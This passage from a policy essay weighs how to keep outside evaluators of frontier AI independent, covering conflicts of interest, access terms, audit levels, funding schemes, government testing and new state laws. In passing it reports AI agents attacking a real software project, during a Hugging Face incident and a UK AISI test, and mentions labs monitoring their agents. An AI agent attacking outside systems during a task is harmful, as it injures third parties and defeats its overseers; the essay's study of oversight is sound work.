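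METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which Transluce designed to be consistent with AEF-1, allows them. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These donations came with no restrictions, and Transluce took nothing from the companies. But people who work for a developer often own shares in it, so more than a third of Transluce's income came from people who might lose money if its findings hurt their employer. Transluce published the figures, so readers can take this into account, though in some experiments advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict.

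In December 2026, Bak-Coleman checked AEF-1 for conflicts of interest that it misses. One question on its checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

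Bak-Coleman notes that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November was discussing a job there, and that a researcher credited in METR's May report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the employment question required. But the May checklist doesn't mention the researcher's time at OpenAI. Two more questions, on past jobs and possible future ones, would cover such ties without excluding anyone.

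AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't explicitly bar the developer's rivals from doing so. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire could assess OpenAI as long as it disclosed the stake. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an AI evaluator funded by a rival of the developer could contribute analysis and leave the verdict to others.

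Other gaps are harder to close. Bak-Coleman objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope that the developer will invite it back. Evaluators could ask their donors about these stakes, but disclosing a hope to be invited back wouldn't give readers new information, because nearly every evaluator has it.

After Bak-Coleman's first article criticised the Forum's members, people involved in the project replied by pointing to the AEF-1 standard, and Bak-Coleman's second article was about that standard. In its open letter of September 2026, the Forum cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and adds that "far more work will be necessary".

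### Developers that restrict the work or punish the result

The open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further than AEF-1 because it covers evaluators who work inside a company. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with many people who run evaluation groups and might do this work. They ask for at least five things:

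1. Developers don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and never make its pay depend on what it finds.
2. Each developer brings in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them tell the public where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Developers can redact only for a limited time and for narrow reasons, such as privacy or security, and evaluators can speak directly to the board.
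4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees.

The fourth condition partly addresses Bak-Coleman's worry about future access, because an evaluator with secure funding depends less on a developer's goodwill. But the letter isn't binding. Two months after it appeared, Transluce agreed to work at OpenAI with less access than an employee has, and without the right to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may reasonably have decided that limited access was better than none, but if the organisation that chairs the Forum accepts less than the Forum's minimum, other developers have little reason to offer more. Evaluators would have more bargaining power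 if they refused weak terms together.

Anthropic's choice of evaluators also tests the first condition. In its October update, Anthropic names Accenture, its partner in a billion-dollar deal, as one of them. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it could lose a lot if the relationship soured.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests ways to make such conditions work in practice. The developer would have to give evaluators any information they asked for, or tell them its specific reason for refusing. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would then announce which recommendations it planned to follow, and report its progress. Serious problems that it failed to fix would go to its board, and eventually to a government body.

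This addresses cases where an evaluator reports a serious problem and nothing happens, which better access alone would not prevent. It also goes well beyond the first trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but they couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

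### Verdicts that promise too much

A hospital that sees the words "independently audited" can't tell whether the auditor spent an afternoon with documents the developer chose or several months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for private auditors, would make this clear by giving each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company, including its computing hardware, its security and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the developer had deceived them about anything important.

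The paper describes AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. The most advanced developers should aim for AAL-2 in the near term, which requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which used interviews and internal data, looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. At either level, auditors can't guarantee that the developer hasn't deceived them, and readers of their report should know that.

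A level describes how thorough an audit was, but a thorough auditor can still be biased. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore also calls for standard contracts, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Some of its authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain business from more auditing, though the safeguards would also restrict those organizations.

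Another reform would limit what a verdict covers. Kalkar and colleagues analyse proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. They argue that an IVO's finding should apply only to a particular version of a system, in a particular use and setting. Before it began, the IVO would write down its question, its methods and the evidence it needed, and it would have to justify any later changes. This would stop an evaluator from quietly replacing a hard test with an easy one after seeing the results.

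Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer can't get a better result by withholding information. An evaluator that must pass or fail a model will often pass it if the developer has withheld the records that would have revealed a problem.

Letting an evaluator answer "insufficient evidence" when developers withhold records can make its passes more reliable. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 models are unsafe, and that an honest evaluator with full access catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The developers of 10 unsafe models and 10 safe ones withhold important records, and without those records the evaluator catches only 30% of unsafe models. If it must pass or fail every model, it passes 9 unsafe models and 72 safe ones, so a model that passes has an 11.1% chance of being unsafe. If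 it answers "insufficient evidence" whenever records are missing, it passes only 2 unsafe models and 63 safe ones, and that chance falls to 3.1%. Half of the 20 models with insufficient evidence are unsafe, so buyers should treat that verdict as a warning.

The rule works only if the verdict hurts the developer. If customers buy the model anyway and regulators do nothing, a developer with something to hide is still safer withholding the records.

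It also helps if evaluators test claims that could be proved wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public reports. Cotra finds most claims about losing control of AI too vague for this, and adds that nobody can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead. If Cotra is right, honest evaluators will have to report "insufficient evidence" for many of the largest safety claims for some time. Apollo's approach would still be useful for narrower claims, such as the claim that a company monitors all of its agents.

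### Developers that choose their own judge

Kalkar and colleagues propose a central fund for AI, like the one that paid the auditors in the Gujarat trial. Companies would have to pay into it by law, and an administrator not controlled by the companies or the evaluators would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Some of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

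American drug companies already pay for scrutiny this way. Since 1992, their fees have helped fund the government's review of their clinical trials, but the government does the reviewing and makes the decision.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading developers pool money for these assessments, starting through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This could begin without a new law, but the companies could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues point to the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust and can't take the money back, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

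The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. One body would be simpler to set up, but an evaluator that displeased it could lose its accreditation and income together. Kalkar and colleagues would govern the fund separately from the body that decides who qualifies.

Any administrator who assigns work to evaluators can have favourites. Drawing lots among the qualified evaluators would leave less room for favouritism, and anyone could watch the draw. Suppose six evaluators qualify, of whom five are honest and catch 80% of unsafe models, and one passes everything. If developers can choose and all choose the lenient one, a 20% risk that a model is unsafe is still 20% after a clean report. If a lottery decides, the lenient evaluator gets a sixth of the work and the risk after a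 clean report falls to 8.3%.

A lottery for AI evaluators would need legal force, because developers would have to open their systems to whoever won. It would also need a bigger pool of evaluators, with several specialists in each field. Kalkar and colleagues describe a market in which evaluations happen when developers invite or hire evaluators. AI evaluation today uses neither random assignment nor a compulsory fund.

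A lottery also doesn't correct a weakness that all six evaluators share. The usual remedy is to give the same question to several evaluators with different backers, such as a group funded by donations, a government institute and a firm paid by the central fund. The fund's reserve could pay for a second evaluation by a team that had not seen the first. AI has had only partial versions of this, such as the joint tests by government institutes.

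### Evaluators who work for governments

In several older industries, the people who inspect a company from the inside are public officials. Bak-Coleman compares embedded AI evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but those inspectors work for the regulator, as bank supervisors do.

A public evaluator doesn't need a developer's fee, so the developer can't punish an unfavorable report by hiring someone else. Government institutes can also handle state secrets, which matters when they test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But unless the law gives it a right to access, a public evaluator still has to ask the developer for it. It also answers to politicians, who may want AI companies to invest in their country, want to use the models themselves, or dislike a particular company.

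Outsiders can find it hard to judge such an evaluator, as the United States shows. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the order states that it does not create one. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

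The government's testers may be excellent, but when their tests are secret, the public can't tell whether a model reached the market because it passed a good test, because it passed a poor one or because its maker had political connections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI systems' output on "institutional faith", and relying on a secret government test requires the same kind of faith.

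The UK AI Security Institute has given outsiders much more information to judge it by, including the account of its own mistakes in the July 2026 test. AISI also reports that the international network of government institutes has completed its first best-practice guidance, meant partly for outside evaluators. If the institutes follow it, their results should be easier to compare. None of this shows that AISI would publish a finding that embarrassed its own ministers. But a reader has more reason to trust an institute that publishes its errors than a framework whose terms are secret, even though neither depends on developers' fees.

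### What the law requires

Most outside evaluation of AI is voluntary, though this has begun to change. The table lists the main requirements, as Charnock and colleagues describe them for Europe and Kalkar and colleagues describe them for the American states.

| Where | What it requires |
|---|---|
| European Union, code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models |
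| Illinois, SB 315 (July 2026) | From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year |
| California, SB 813 (September 2026) | Evaluators can apply for official status as IVOs, but developers don't have to use them |
| California, AB 1405 (September 2026) | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 (May 2026) | The state can approve up to five IVOs for a voluntary pilot |

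Much in the European code depends on the words "qualified" and "independent". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on what they should mean.

Illinois has the firmest requirement, but developers there will still hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. The law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers. How much this achieves will depend on whether an auditor can count as financially independent while hoping the same developer will rehire it next year. Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include publishing a safety framework. An auditor could find that a developer had met them all without showing that the developer's models were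 safe.

The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks, so they won't show whether a hospital's sepsis alert works. Kalkar and colleagues criticise this focus in most of the new laws. They think companies and public bodies that use AI need evidence of how it performs in their own setting, and that developers should have to share information with evaluators who test it there. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system, and failed to supply that data in full or on time when the state's auditor asked for it. A hospital that needs records from its software supplier could have the same problem.

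Connecticut encourages companies to have their AI systems evaluated by letting those that pass use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. This may attract companies that would otherwise avoid evaluation, but it also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a patient harmed by a faulty sepsis alert might have a harder time in court because an evaluator missed the fault and approved the alert.

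Two federal proposals would go further than the states. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill from July 2026, licensed IVOs would assess the largest developers every six months. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also provides for audits twice a year, but would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would stop developers from using lawsuits to silence evaluators. It would also protect careless evaluators from lawsuits by people they had misled, and fear of such lawsuits may help keep financial auditors honest. A narrower law could protect evaluators only from lawsuits by the companies they judge.

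### Researchers who could face a ban or a lawsuit

People who have no contract with the developer find many faults in AI systems. A university researcher who gets a hospital's chatbot to reveal patients' records has no need to please its developer, but the developer can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged such evaluation.

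The brief proposes a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish people who do such research in good faith. This would add evaluators more cheaply than any of the other reforms, and would bring in people no developer had chosen. But they would mostly work from outside, so they would be better at finding faults in products on sale than at judging models in development.

*Frontier AI Auditing* would make such protection conditional on following established good practice. The AISI incident shows why, since the institute meant no harm but its test let an agent attack a real software project. A researcher who ran the same test on a home computer without monitoring shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by calling it research.

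### Tests that need little trust in anyone

If an evaluator publishes its questions, its code and the exact version of the model it tested, anyone with access to that version can rerun the test. Readers then don't need to know who paid the evaluator, because a rival can expose a false result. But developers can also read the questions and train their next model on the answers.

Keeping the questions secret solves that problem but requires trust in whoever keeps them. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme run by NIST, the US government's standards institute, lets developers submit models for testing on unseen data in an environment they can't access. A developer can't tune its model to questions it has never had, so readers don't have to trust it not to cheat. They do have to trust NIST to keep the data secret and report the scores correctly. As the FrontierMath affair showed, they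 also need to know who else has seen the questions.

An evaluator could reduce how much trust it needs by publishing a digital fingerprint of its test before running it. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone can calculate from the full set of questions but that doesn't reveal them. After the test, the evaluator would release the questions and write new ones for the next round. Outsiders could then check the released questions against the fingerprint to confirm that the evaluator hadn't swapped them after seeing the results. They could also rerun the test if the developer kept the tested version of the system available.

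Outsiders can test evaluators in much the same way. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, where examiners take proficiency tests that a supervisor can mix into their ordinary work without telling them. An accreditor could similarly slip a model with a planted flaw into an AI evaluator's routine work, and later release the model so that others could confirm the flaw. But Kalkar and colleagues report that nobody yet has the criteria or the institutions to accredit AI evaluators, so evaluators don't have to take this test to get work.
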